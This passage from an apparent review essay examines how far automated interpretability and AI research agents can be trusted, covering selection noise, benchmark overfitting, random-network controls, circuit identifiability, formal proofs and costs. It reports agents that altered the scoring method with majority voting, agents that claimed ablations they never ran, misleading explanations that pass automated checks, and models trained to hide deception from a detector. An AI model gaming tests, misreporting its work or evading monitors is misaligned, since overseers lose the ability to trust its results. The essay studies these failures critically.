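When the variants really do differ, picking the best one is useful, though its lead is still exaggerated. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use a standard result for this. If s is the spread in true quality and e is the noise, then on average:

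true lead over the other variants = s² / (s² + e²) × measured lead

With s and e both at 0.01, the best of 100 variants would score about 0.035 above the average, but its true lead would be about 0.018. If the true differences were only a third as large as the noise, only a tenth of the measured lead would be real. True differences are usually this small relative to the noise late in a search, after the easy improvements have been found. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) makes the same point about agents that start from a strong baseline, because the differences between their candidates are often within the evaluation noise.

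Hu and Tang measured the effect in loops where language models rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and a program scored them on a small set of questions and kept the best one if it beat the current version. They also scored the results on 600 questions that the loop never used. When the loop reused the same 16 questions throughout, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on the unused questions. With 256 questions, it was 1 to 5 points higher. In one experiment with 16 questions, a newer model started from instructions that were already good. Its score rose by 12.5 points on one task and 14.1 on another, while accuracy on the unused questions fell by 2.2 points on the first task and did not change on the second.

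In a case closer to interpretability, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for better probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks from a model's internal activity (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). They used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the best programs found so far, to try about 2,500 designs. The error on the data used for the search dropped sharply early on. The team attributes this drop to "climbing randomness", because some random starting weights happen to suit the particular mix of errors that the search was minimising. On separate test data, the designs improved less than the search scores suggested.

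The final design was still a real improvement. It cut test error from 3.53 percent to 2.53 percent, which closed about half of the gap between the original design and the best possible probe. The team then compared the two designs by training each 100 times, picking the run that did best on validation data and resampling the results. The final design won more than 96 percent of the time, but it did no better than a probe the researchers had designed themselves.

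In a comment on Chanin's post, one of the team suspected that many gains from automated research are noise, because AI systems can try so many more ideas than people. The comment cites a search by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which the last improvement was a change of random seed. Chanin agreed that the SAE experiment probably had a lot of this noise too, but thought the method was worthwhile even if 90 percent of the results were noise.

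Chanin may be conceding too much. For the best of 100 useless variants to lead by 0.09, the scores would need a standard deviation of about 0.036 from noise alone. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained each SAE from five seeds, and for most designs the spread in scores was too small to see on their graphs. Luck could explain the apparent benefit of the very minor change that gives more weight to badly reconstructed examples, but not the rise from 0.88 to 0.97.

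### Overfitting to one benchmark

The more serious doubt about the experiment is that a repeatable gain may not help on other models. If Claude's SAE scored 0.97 because it suited the particular features of SynthSAEBench-16k, it would score 0.97 again with every new seed. New examples wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the program draws them from the same 16,384 features, with the same family trees and frequencies. Chanin shares this doubt and suspects that Claude tuned the method too closely to that one model. The 0.3 setting was best on the benchmark but seemed to break on language models, which is consistent with such tuning.

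The broad results seem to hold when the synthetic model changes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the correlations, the frequencies and the depth of the family trees, and the overall pattern stayed the same, with the Matryoshka design generally best at finding features. Claude's settings need a separate test because, unlike those designs, they were chosen by a search on the benchmark.

*Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* also warns that a candidate can raise its average score by improving on easy cases while getting worse on hard ones. In an SAE with 4,096 latents, mean F1 could rise from 0.95 to 0.96 even if 100 latents for rare features stopped working, provided the others improved by about 0.034 each. Those 100 latents might be the ones a safety researcher cares about, so a search should report scores for rare and common features separately.

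### How to check a gain

The right check depends on where a false gain would come from:

| Possible source of a false gain | Would a rerun with a new seed reveal it? | What would |
|---|---|---|
| A lucky training run | Yes | New seeds |
| Test questions that happen to suit the method | No | Questions the search never used |
| Peculiarities of one benchmark | No | New synthetic models, then real ones |
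| A change to how the program computes the score | No | A separate scoring program that the agent can't edit |

*AutoScientists* (2026), which describes teams of research agents, builds a check with fresh seeds into the search. The system estimates the noise from repeated runs of the same code. It accepts an improvement of more than two standard deviations immediately, and a smaller one only if a second run confirms it. This helps, but it isn't strict enough for a long search. Of 1,000 useless variants, about 23 would beat an accurately measured baseline by more than two standard deviations by luck. If the system required the same margin again in a second run, fewer than one would pass on average.

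Hu and Tang recommend holding out some questions from the search. In their loops with 16 questions, scoring the first and last versions on 64 held-out questions used a tenth of the loop's budget. This removed the average exaggeration of the gain and cut the typical error in the estimate from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still as large as many of the gains, and they estimate that resolving differences of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

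Accurate measurement doesn't by itself improve the search. Hu and Tang also tried stricter rules for accepting changes, including one that confirmed each winner on a second half of the questions, but none beat keeping the highest score over a whole run. Stricter rules reject some real improvements along with the lucky changes.

Held-out data becomes a less reliable test if the agent keeps using it during the search. *Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery* (2026) explains that if the search has never touched the final data, the possible error from picking a winner depends only on the number of finished programs that enter the final round. If the search has used that data, a guarantee would have to cover every program the agent could have written. With noise of 0.01 and equally good finalists, the winner's score would be about 0.006 too high with two finalists and 0.015 too high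 with ten. A single finalist would have no such bias. Researchers should therefore fix the number of finalists before the search starts and report every final score.

Chanin plans to build a set of synthetic models with different properties. A commenter suggests having a second Claude look for properties, within reasonable limits, that make the new SAE fail. Some of these models should stay hidden from the search agent until the search is over, so that it can't overfit to the whole set. Bussmann's method would take little compute to check this way because it needs no special training. But every model in the set would represent features as directions, so none could reveal a failure that occurs only when real features take some other form.

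The scoring program should be protected, because Lange and colleagues found that agents sometimes changed the test. Their system was meant to improve the training of a small mathematics model. In two of three runs with one agent, the new program instead let the model answer each question several times and take a majority vote, which raised the score without improving the training. The instructions hadn't forbidden this and the automatic checks missed it, so the team found it only by reading the programs. Their system limits the harm by keeping separate programs and data for the search and the final test. A rule that the agent may not change how the model answers would have prevented the problem.

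SAEs have to be tested on real language models as the last step, and the cost of that test is another reason to allow few finalists. By Chanin's estimate, testing Claude's five changes one by one would cost $5,000 or more. It would be cheaper to settle the design on hidden synthetic models first, then compare one finished SAE with the standard one on real language models, using several seeds and only the measures that passed Chanin's audit.

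## What tests on samples cannot establish

Better experiments can reduce selection noise, rule out memorised answers and make up for what particular tests miss. But any test covers a finite set of texts and checks only what an explanation predicts about them. An explanation that passes every test could still fail on rare inputs, and a different explanation might pass the same tests.

### Rare inputs

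A test without failures does put an upper limit on the failure rate. If an explanation fails on a share p of all texts, the chance that n random texts contain no failure is:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If an explanation fails on a fraction p of texts, the chance that it passes on n randomly chosen texts is 5 percent when pn is about 3. After n texts without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 texts, the limit is 0.1 percent, or about 1,000 failures in every million texts.

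Halving the limit takes twice as many passages. At the price EleutherAI estimated in 2024 for detection with Claude, judging 3,000 passages would cost about $1.50 per neuron, or about $700,000 for all the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. Lowering the limit to one in a million would cost 1,000 times as much.

Even then, a unit might respond to one odd phrase that no sample contains. A deliberate search can be much better than random sampling at finding such phrases, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues showed with supposedly dead latents. But a deliberate search that finds no failure doesn't give a limit like 3/n, because nobody knows how likely the search was to find a failure if one existed.

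The rule of three also assumes that the test texts come from the same source as the texts the explanation will later be used on. If they don't, the explanation may not hold. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), researchers ran BERT, an early language model from Google, on a large set of sentences and looked at those that most strongly activated a neuron in the last layer. These sentences seemed to share a clear meaning, but on another dataset the same neuron seemed to mean something else. The same happened with combinations of neurons.

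The paper attributes the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal activity and partly to common datasets, which each cover only a narrow range of possible English. To see how a narrow dataset can mislead, suppose a unit's activation is the sum of two scores, one for how much a sentence is about sport and one for how much it is about law. In a collection of match reports, the law score hardly varies, so the sentences that activate the unit most strongly are all about sport, while in a collection of court rulings they are all about law. A label based on either collection alone would be wrong, but held-out passages from the same collection would still confirm it.

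The paper recommends testing on several datasets, which would expose this unit. There is also some evidence that recent explanations are less tied to their data, including the record-setting passages that a model wrote from Tigges and colleagues' neuron descriptions. But several datasets still cover only known kinds of text, and a safety team may need the explanation to hold in a situation that nobody thought to include.

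### What a random network scores

A high score might also reflect something other than what the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks that had learned nothing. They replaced the weights of Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with random numbers of a similar size. They then trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the original and random versions, had a Llama model label 100 latents from each SAE, and scored the labels by fuzzing.

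The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest. The test was measuring something, because scores fell almost to the level of guessing when the team replaced each token's usual list of numbers in the trained model with random noise, generated afresh every time the token appeared.

It was probably measuring the structure of the text. A random network still receives the same numbers whenever it reads the same word, and much of that regularity survives its layers. Suppose the input is a sum of a few active directions, as the superposition hypothesis holds. A random matrix W changes the directions but not which ones are active:

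W × (sum of strength × direction) = sum of strength × (W × direction)

An SAE can therefore find latents in a random network that fire on particular words, and "fires on the word 'span'" is a true and easily tested explanation. Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores did not reflect. Latents in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens than those in the random networks, which mostly responded to one or a few.

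Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and restricted the SAE. In one version, each latent's direction stayed at its random starting value. In another, the encoder's weights did, so that training could adjust only the thresholds and the decoder. In a "soft-frozen" version, each direction could turn a little but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The paper reports these scores for Gemma-2-2B:

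| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Restricted SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognising a property of text from a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making a targeted change to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The soft-frozen version matched fully trained SAEs on interpretability, but it is a weaker control than the versions with fully fixed parts, because its latents could still learn a good deal. A cosine of 0.8 with the starting direction allows a turn of about 37 degrees, so a latent that started at right angles to a real feature could end up 53 degrees from it, with a cosine of 0.6.

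Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on synthetic data with 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, although they reconstructed about 71 percent of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. SAEs did better on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic benchmark, perhaps because it was easier. It has 34 active features in 768 dimensions, while the data above has 20 in only 100, so its features interfere with one another far more. Nobody knows which dataset is closer to a real language model.

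These results show that a high average score doesn't establish that an SAE has found what the model learned. They don't show that the individual explanations are false, or that SAEs find nothing in trained models, and Heap and colleagues explicitly reject the second conclusion. The results also don't undermine tests that measure how a unit affects useful predictions, since a random network makes none. When Templeton and colleagues forced on a latent for coding errors, the model wrote an imaginary error message. This showed that the latent affects the model's output, which no label score could have shown.

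*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes making such controls routine. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested so many places that some matched by chance. For neural networks, the paper recommends running the whole method on B randomised networks as well as the real one, and calculating:

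p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

If 4 of 100 random networks score as high as the real network, p is 5/101, or about 0.05. Just 20 random networks are enough to get p below 0.05 if none of them scores as high.

The paper applies the test to probes that read a property of text from a model's internal activity. Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing, but no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from the results for 100 random networks. Only the middle layers passed the test for parts of speech. For the locations of places, probes on a small trained Pythia model did clearly better than those on random networks by the last layers.

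A layer that fails the comparison with a random network can still contain the information. Often the information is already present in the words themselves, and the probe gives no good evidence that training added to it. The choice of random network also determines which part of training is tested. Randomising everything except the model's learned word representations shows what the later layers add, while randomising those too shows what the whole of training adds.

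### Several explanations that fit

More than one explanation can fit even after a tester has checked every possible input. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) give a toy network with six units and two inputs, each 0 or 1. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its units are on. Three units matter here. U copies the second input, V copies the first, and W is on if the inputs differ.

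| First input | Second input | U | V | W | Output with only U | Output with only V and W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The full network always outputs the second input, as do the circuit made of U alone and the circuit made of V and W. U copies that input, while V and W reconstruct it from the first input and the comparison. Removing either V or W would break the second circuit, so it passes a common test for having no unnecessary parts. If a search found this circuit first, the test would give no reason to continue.

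Standard tests don't always lead to the simplest circuit, even though one might prefer U for its simplicity. *An Evaluation of Circuit Evaluation Metrics* shows that a circuit can pass the standard tests for faithfulness, completeness and minimality and still contain a smaller circuit that passes all three.

Choosing the simplest accurate explanation can still leave more than one candidate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which units A and B both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either is on. Each unit produces the right output when the other is switched off, so the two one-unit circuits are equally simple and accurate. In statistical terms, the explanation is not identifiable, because the evidence is not enough to choose between them.

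The tester can distinguish these explanations by forcing A on while the input is 0. The network then outputs 1, but the explanation "only B matters" predicts 0, so it is wrong. Forcing B on instead of A rules out "only A matters", which leaves the explanation that includes both units. Interchange interventions, like the ones Huang and colleagues ran on numbers and verbs, force units on and off in this way, so they can separate explanations that simple ablation can't. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

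If two explanations both make correct predictions, it is reasonable not to care which is right until someone changes the network. Suppose a developer wants to remove a dangerous piece of knowledge, finds that A carries it, and deletes A. If B carries it too, the network still has that knowledge.

It is unclear how common the problem is in large models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites exhaustive searches of toy models that found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, including in random networks. The evidence from language models is indirect. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites work in which one discovery method produced markedly different circuits when researchers merely paraphrased the prompts. Some of that difference could be sampling noise, which more prompts would reduce. But if several circuits fit equally well, more prompts of the same kind won't single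 one out, and the result should be reported as a list of those circuits.

There is also a risk of dismissing sound explanations as illusions. Makelov et al. (2023) argued that some interventions on directions inside a model appear to confirm an explanation only because they activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) answer that by this definition even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions. They attribute the cases seen in practice to how Makelov et al. trained and evaluated their method. So an alternative pathway isn't enough to discredit an explanation, and a critic should also be able to name a prediction on which a rival explanation does better.

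### Proof in place of sampling

A proof could cover all inputs at once. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used an explanation of a small network to prove that the network is usually right. They trained 151 networks, each with one attention head and no multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. According to their explanation, the head attends much more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4.

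The network has only 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so a computer can check them all. This is also a proof, but it needs no explanation of the network, and it quickly becomes impossible for longer inputs because each extra number multiplies the work by 64. Using the explanation reduces the number of cases to check. For example, the team proved that if the network is right on certain simpler inputs, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the related inputs with four. The proofs that need the least computation use more of the explanation and check even fewer cases.

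| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder limits on some terms | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first and loses less than five points of accuracy. All the figures are for the same networks, so the drop from 99.9 to 70.2 percent comes from what the explanation leaves out.

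Unlike sampling, the method can't turn a wrong explanation into a false guarantee, because the proof assumes the worst about everything the explanation doesn't cover. Suppose the explained part of the network puts the right answer 5 points ahead of its nearest rival. If the rest of the network can shift the gap by at most 3 points, the answer is certainly right. If the best provable limit is 6 points, the input counts as a failure, even if the real shift is only half a point. A poor explanation therefore leads to a weak guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends grading explanations from any source this way, using the strength of the guarantee to measure accuracy and how much computation the proof takes to measure simplicity.

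The same worst-case rule makes the method hard to extend to larger models. Suppose a model has 100 unexplained parts, each of which can shift the gap by 0.1 in either direction. If the shifts are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the total is typically about 1. But a proof has to allow for a total of 10 unless it can rule out that all the shifts are in the same direction. With 10,000 parts, the typical total is about 10, but such a proof has to allow for 1,000.

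Gross and colleagues had this problem even with a single attention head. When they simplified each of four matrices separately, the errors were small, but the worst-case bound on their combined effect was orders of magnitude larger than the actual effect, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. Replacing strict proof with an argument about what typically happens could avoid the problem, but the guarantee would no longer be certain.

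Finding an explanation can be as hard as proving something with it. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) shows that one basic kind of question about a network's decision is NP-complete, even for networks with only a few layers, so every known method that handles all cases can become impractically slow as the network grows. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) show in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that many versions of the search for circuits are also intractable, some even when an approximate answer would be enough.

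How hard the search is depends on what the circuit has to satisfy. In a model with 458,752 neurons, such as Llama-3.1-8B, a program can find a circuit with at least one indispensable part in about 19 tests, because it can halve the search range at each step. Finding a circuit in which every part is indispensable can take up to about 200 billion tests by the straightforward method. A search for the smallest possible circuit has 2^458,752 candidates.

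These results describe the worst case, and real networks may be easier to analyze. Arora and colleagues found a circuit of about 200 neurons for verb agreement without trying every combination. But they couldn't prove that no smaller circuit would work, and the complexity results suggest that such a proof will usually be infeasible.

Hadad and colleagues have taken formal guarantees furthest towards practical networks. They join an image classifier and a candidate circuit so that both receive the same input, then use a program called a verifier to prove that their outputs never differ by more than a set amount. The proof covers a given image and every slight change to its pixels. They compared circuits found this way with circuits that had only passed tests on sampled images:

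| Task | Sampled circuits that held up under all slight changes | Time per sampled circuit | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

None of the proved circuits failed, and they were only slightly larger than the circuits tested on samples. Most of the sample-tested circuits failed somewhere very close to the images they had passed on, which is strong evidence that tests on samples miss real failures. Searching for proved circuits took roughly 2,000 to 18,000 times as long, on networks far smaller than a language model.

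The guarantee also covers only the chosen images and slight variations of them, so the rule of three still applies to the choice of images. Text is more difficult. A slightly brighter photograph of a stop sign still shows a stop sign, but a word cannot be changed that slightly, and replacing "can" with "can't" reverses the meaning of a sentence. *Certified Circuits* offers a different guarantee, that the circuit a method finds will stay the same if the dataset changes within set limits. This addresses instability, but a stable circuit could still be interpreted wrongly.

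In mathematics, a proof checker can settle whether a theorem follows from its assumptions. The theorem is an exact statement and the checker confirms every step, so it doesn't matter how many attempts failed first or whether a person or a machine wrote the proof. "The network names the largest of four numbers" is also an exact statement. Most explanations in ordinary language can't be checked this way because their terms have no formal definition. For example, nobody has formally defined "informal French" in the explanation "This neuron fires on informal French." Someone could replace the phrase with an exact list of words and prove a statement about that list, but people would still have to judge whether the list captures what the phrase means.

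### When the explainer and the judge agree too easily

Most tests use AI judges, which may share the explainer's mistakes. In most tests, this can't make a plainly false explanation pass, because the judge's predictions are checked against the subject model's real activations. The greater risk is that the judge and the explainer understand a word differently from a human reader. Suppose a neuron fires on tomatoes, cucumbers and apples, and the explainer calls it "fruit". A judge that also uses the word in its botanical sense predicts the activations correctly, so the explanation gets full marks. A person who thinks of tomatoes and cucumbers as vegetables would wrongly predict that the neuron doesn't fire on them.

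The model that writes the labels and the model that judges them are often related. For example, Heap and colleagues used one Llama model for both tasks, and Choi and colleagues trained their judge on descriptions from a model similar to their explainer.

A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose 100 labels would mislead people and a judge catches 90 of them. An equally accurate second judge with independent errors would catch about nine of the remaining ten, but one with exactly the same errors would catch none. Judges from different companies may fall in between, because they are trained on much of the same text.

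Paraphrasing hardly changed the simulation and detection scores in van der Ben and colleagues' study, which suggests that the judges weren't relying on particular wordings. But paraphrases wouldn't reveal a shared misunderstanding of the concept itself. To detect one, testers need people to make predictions from the labels, at least for a random sample of units.

Researchers have shown that language models can write misleading explanations that pass automated checks, so testers who want to guard against deception by the explainer can't treat agreement between two models as independent confirmation.

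### Concepts with no short description

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that models may use concepts and methods that people don't know. One of their examples is a network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. With 113 numbers, 100 + 50 gives 37. The network treated each number as an angle and combined the angles with rules from trigonometry, such as:

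cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

A unit in such a network might have the activation cos(2π × 5n / 113) for the number n. The five inputs that activate it most strongly are 0, 45, 68, 23 and 90. An explainer given only this list would probably write "various numbers", and a person might do no better. The formula is short and predicts every activation exactly, but the explainer would have to look for waves to find it.

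Other units may have no short description. Suppose a unit depends on just ten yes-or-no properties of a text. These properties can occur in 1,024 combinations, and the unit could be on or off for each, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, possible patterns. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows only about 10²³⁵ strings of 50 words. So in any language with a vocabulary of that size, almost none of the possible patterns have a 50-word description.

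The patterns that units in trained networks respond to aren't random, and the many successful labels show that a large share of units are far simpler than random patterns would be. A longer description could also cover a complicated unit and pass every test. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points to studies in which people could mentally simulate only a handful of interacting parts. A description with 40 pages of exceptions might let a judge predict a neuron perfectly without helping anyone understand it, and it would get the same score as an equally predictive description that people could understand.

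Units with no short description can't be identified by their low scores, because the unit in the clock example would also score low until someone tried the right formula. The 2 to 4 percent of neuron poles that Cammarata's audit couldn't explain may include some that have no short description and some whose short description hasn't been found.

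## The argument that automation will make models understandable

Units with no short description limit what any search can find, whatever its budget. Optimists about automation expect such units to be rare, and expect AI agents to find and test descriptions of all the others. Their argument has five premises:

1. Most units have short, true descriptions.
2. A cheap test separates true descriptions from false ones.
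3. Descriptions of units combine into explanations of behaviour.
4. The cost of the search falls faster than models grow.
5. The result is complete enough to support decisions about safety.

No author defends all five premises. Cammarata comes closest by defending the first and third, and wants researchers to "run experiments at agentic scale to test explanations". People with different aims support the other premises, and some of them would reject the conclusion.

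### Short, true descriptions

Tigges and colleagues state the first premise most plainly, calling neurons "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable units of computation". Their agents' descriptions did well on several tests, and Cammarata's audit also supports the premise.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Leo Gao of OpenAI, gives some evidence against this argument. It discusses models that OpenAI researchers trained from scratch to have simpler circuits. The parts of the circuits they isolated were often very easy to understand, but neurons and connections picked at random from the whole model were "generally not nearly as interpretable".

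It would be surprising if random neurons were harder to interpret in a model built for clarity than in an ordinary one. Perhaps neurons in smaller models have broader functions, as Cammarata found in image models, or perhaps Gao's standard for "interpretable" is stricter. Running Goodfire's agents on random neurons from the OpenAI models would help distinguish between these explanations.

### A cheap test

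*Prospects for Alignment Automation* argues that AI systems are likely to make progress on interpretability because a program can check the results. The post doesn't extend this argument to research on whether an AI seeks power or accepts correction, where no such check exists. Even within interpretability, it predicts that simple automation will work only on problems with "well-specified objectives". Whether a neuron fires on a given sentence is a well-specified question, much more so than whether a model is trying to deceive its users.

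Cheap search also makes the test's job harder, because it produces more false descriptions. Suppose a test accepts 95 percent of true descriptions and 5 percent of false ones:

| False candidates for each true one | Share of accepted candidates that are true |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 9 | 68% |
| 99 | 16% |

With 99 false candidates for each true one, the test would have to accept only 0.05 percent of false descriptions to bring the share of accepted descriptions that are true back to 95 percent. Keeping only the best-scoring candidate helps if the true one scores highest, but several common tests can't distinguish a correct description from one that is too broad.

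Gao proposes a much stricter test, which replaces a model's activations with ones simulated from the explanations and checks whether the model still performs as well. Gao writes that every existing method gets "a score of precisely zero" on the strictest measures researchers have thought of. Gao isn't discouraged, because this leaves plenty of room to measure progress, starting with weaker versions. A year later, Goodfire made real progress on a weaker version of the test by simulating neurons. Simulating every neuron at once would be harder, because errors in early layers would change the inputs to later ones.

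Agents also write up whole studies, which are harder to check than a single description. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan describes a system that checks whether an agent followed its plan, whether its experiments give the same results when repeated, and whether its findings extend to new cases. Tan reports that agents sometimes claimed to have run ablations when the code showed otherwise. Tan worries that automated research needs automated evaluators, and that nobody yet has good tools for evaluating those evaluators. This is a small problem for descriptions of single neurons, because the subject model supplies the correct activations. For a written account of a circuit, someone still has to judge whether the experiments support the claim.

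### From units to behaviour

Some good examples support the third premise, such as the circuit of about 200 neurons for verb agreement. Gao compares the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to name the recipient of a gift with circuits in the models OpenAI trained for simplicity. The GPT-2 circuit contains more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and the published account doesn't try to explain the MLPs. In OpenAI's simplified models, about half a dozen channels and neurons were enough for behaviours of similar complexity, and someone can often understand such a circuit fully in a day.

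However, these are not the models people use. Gao guesses that the technique could be extended to existing models, for instance by training a simple model to match a large one on a narrow range of text.

A commenter on Gao's post raises a problem that more labels wouldn't solve. When a researcher switches off one part of a model, other parts often make up for some of the loss. Suppose a head adds 3 points to the right answer's score, and a backup head adds 2.5 points when the first is off. Switching off the first head lowers the score by only 0.5, so an agent would conclude that the head hardly matters. The agent could find the backup by switching off both heads, but it would have to know which pair to try.

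Another commenter, a mathematician, asks whether researchers might find a correct explanation for every narrow kind of text and still have none that holds for all text. A library of 1,000 circuits, each tested on its own kind of prompt, might then fail to explain what the model does on a prompt that mixes two kinds. This matters for safety because attackers trying to get past a model's safeguards have good reason to write unusual mixtures. Nobody has shown that large models have this problem, but tests on one task at a time wouldn't reveal it.

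### The cost of the search

The optimists have a stronger case on cost. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons, so explaining them all would cost $458,752 at an assumed $1 of agent work each. Published costs are close to $1 per unit. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per SAE latent, and reruns of the image-model agent MAIA cost about $0.65 and $1.16 per neuron.

| Method | Cost per neuron | All 458,752 neurons |
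|---|---|---|
| Transluce's one-pass labels, both poles | $0.046 | $21,100 |
| Agent, lowest cost in the LessWrong study | $0.39 | $179,000 |
| Agent, assumed cost | $1.00 | $459,000 |
| Agent, highest cost in the LessWrong study | $1.70 | $780,000 |

Explaining the two poles separately would double the agent figures, to at most about $1.6 million. A stronger agent might cost more, since the LessWrong study used a small model.

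Larger models have more neurons, but the number grows more slowly than the number of weights. In most recent models, each neuron has two lists of input weights and one list of output weights, each as long as the list of numbers that the model keeps for a token. So:

number of neurons = MLP weights / (3 × length of the list)

In Llama-3.1-8B, the MLPs have about 5.6 billion weights and the list has 4,096 numbers, which gives the 458,752 neurons. A model with a trillion MLP weights and lists of 7,000 numbers would have 177 times as many weights but only 104 times as many neurons, or about 48 million. At $1 per neuron, the total cost would be $48 million, which a leading AI company could pay.

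It is less clear that costs are falling faster than models grow. EleutherAI's pipeline made one-pass labels far cheaper, but switching from those labels to agents added more cost than the pipeline saved. Still, if the total cost is affordable, the optimists don't need costs to fall that fast. They can also use cheap labels for most units and agents only for those that seem important.

Costs would fall further if small models could explain large ones. tsogt, in *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy* (November 2026), asserts that "weaker models can interpret larger models". The post bases this on the platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that different models come to represent the world in similar ways. Transluce's results give the claim some support, since its small trained explainer matched a human expert on the score it was trained for. But OpenAI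 found in 2023 that more capable explainers wrote better explanations. Even if models converge, a large model may have concepts that a small one lacks, and people most need explanations of those concepts.

These figures cover only single units. The neurons of Llama-3.1-8B form about 105 billion pairs, so testing every pair for interactions would cost about $105 billion at $1 each. Researchers can avoid most of that cost by estimating which neurons matter for a behaviour, as Arora and colleagues did. But nobody can work out the total cost for all behaviours, because nobody has a complete list of a model's behaviours. Researchers would also have to repeat some of the work whenever a company updates its model. Barez and colleagues say that regulators should re-evaluate earlier analyses after any fine-tuning.

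### Enough for a safety decision

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has defended a modest version of the fifth premise. In a July 2025 interview with Wiblin, Nanda argued that picking up 90 percent of the concepts a model uses, 90 percent of the time, should "help us muddle through" if other safety methods fill the gaps.

How much that helps depends on which concepts go undetected. Together, the two figures mean that the tools detect about 81 percent of the uses of a model's concepts. Suppose a harmful plan involves five concepts. If the tools miss each one independently, they miss all five about one time in 4,000. If all five are among the 10 percent of concepts that the tools can't read, the tools miss the plan every time.

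The same applies to units that nobody has explained. If Cammarata's estimate of 2 to 4 percent held for Llama-3.1-8B, roughly 18,000 to 37,000 of its 917,504 neuron poles would remain unexplained. If these were spread at random, a circuit of 200 poles would contain four to eight of them on average, and the other poles might still be enough to identify the circuit. But if they were concentrated instead, they could fill 90 to 180 circuits of that size.

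They may not be spread at random. Abilities that people lack, or that a model rarely uses, are probably harder to describe than common ones. Training could make this worse. As another commenter on Gao's post points out, optimising a model against an interpretability tool encourages it to hide what the tool detects. If a developer trains a model until a deception detector stops firing, the model may have stopped deceiving people, or it may now represent deception in a way the detector can't read. Using the detector only to choose between finished models would reduce this pressure but not remove it.

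Researchers could partly check this by fixing all the unexplained units at their average activations and measuring whether the model's answers to dangerous requests change more than its answers to ordinary ones. A large change would show that these units matter for safety. If the change were small, the units could still matter for requests the researchers hadn't tried.

An incomplete set of explanations can still support some decisions. If an auditor finds a mechanism that makes a model sabotage code, and experiments confirm it, the company has good reason to delay release, even if many other neurons remain unexplained. But an incomplete set can't establish that the model is safe, because the unexplained parts could contain other harmful mechanisms. The commenter who raised self-repair argues more generally that answering any question about a model with certainty requires showing that there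 is "no hidden structure anywhere" that makes the answer wrong.

### Four views of what to do with AI labour

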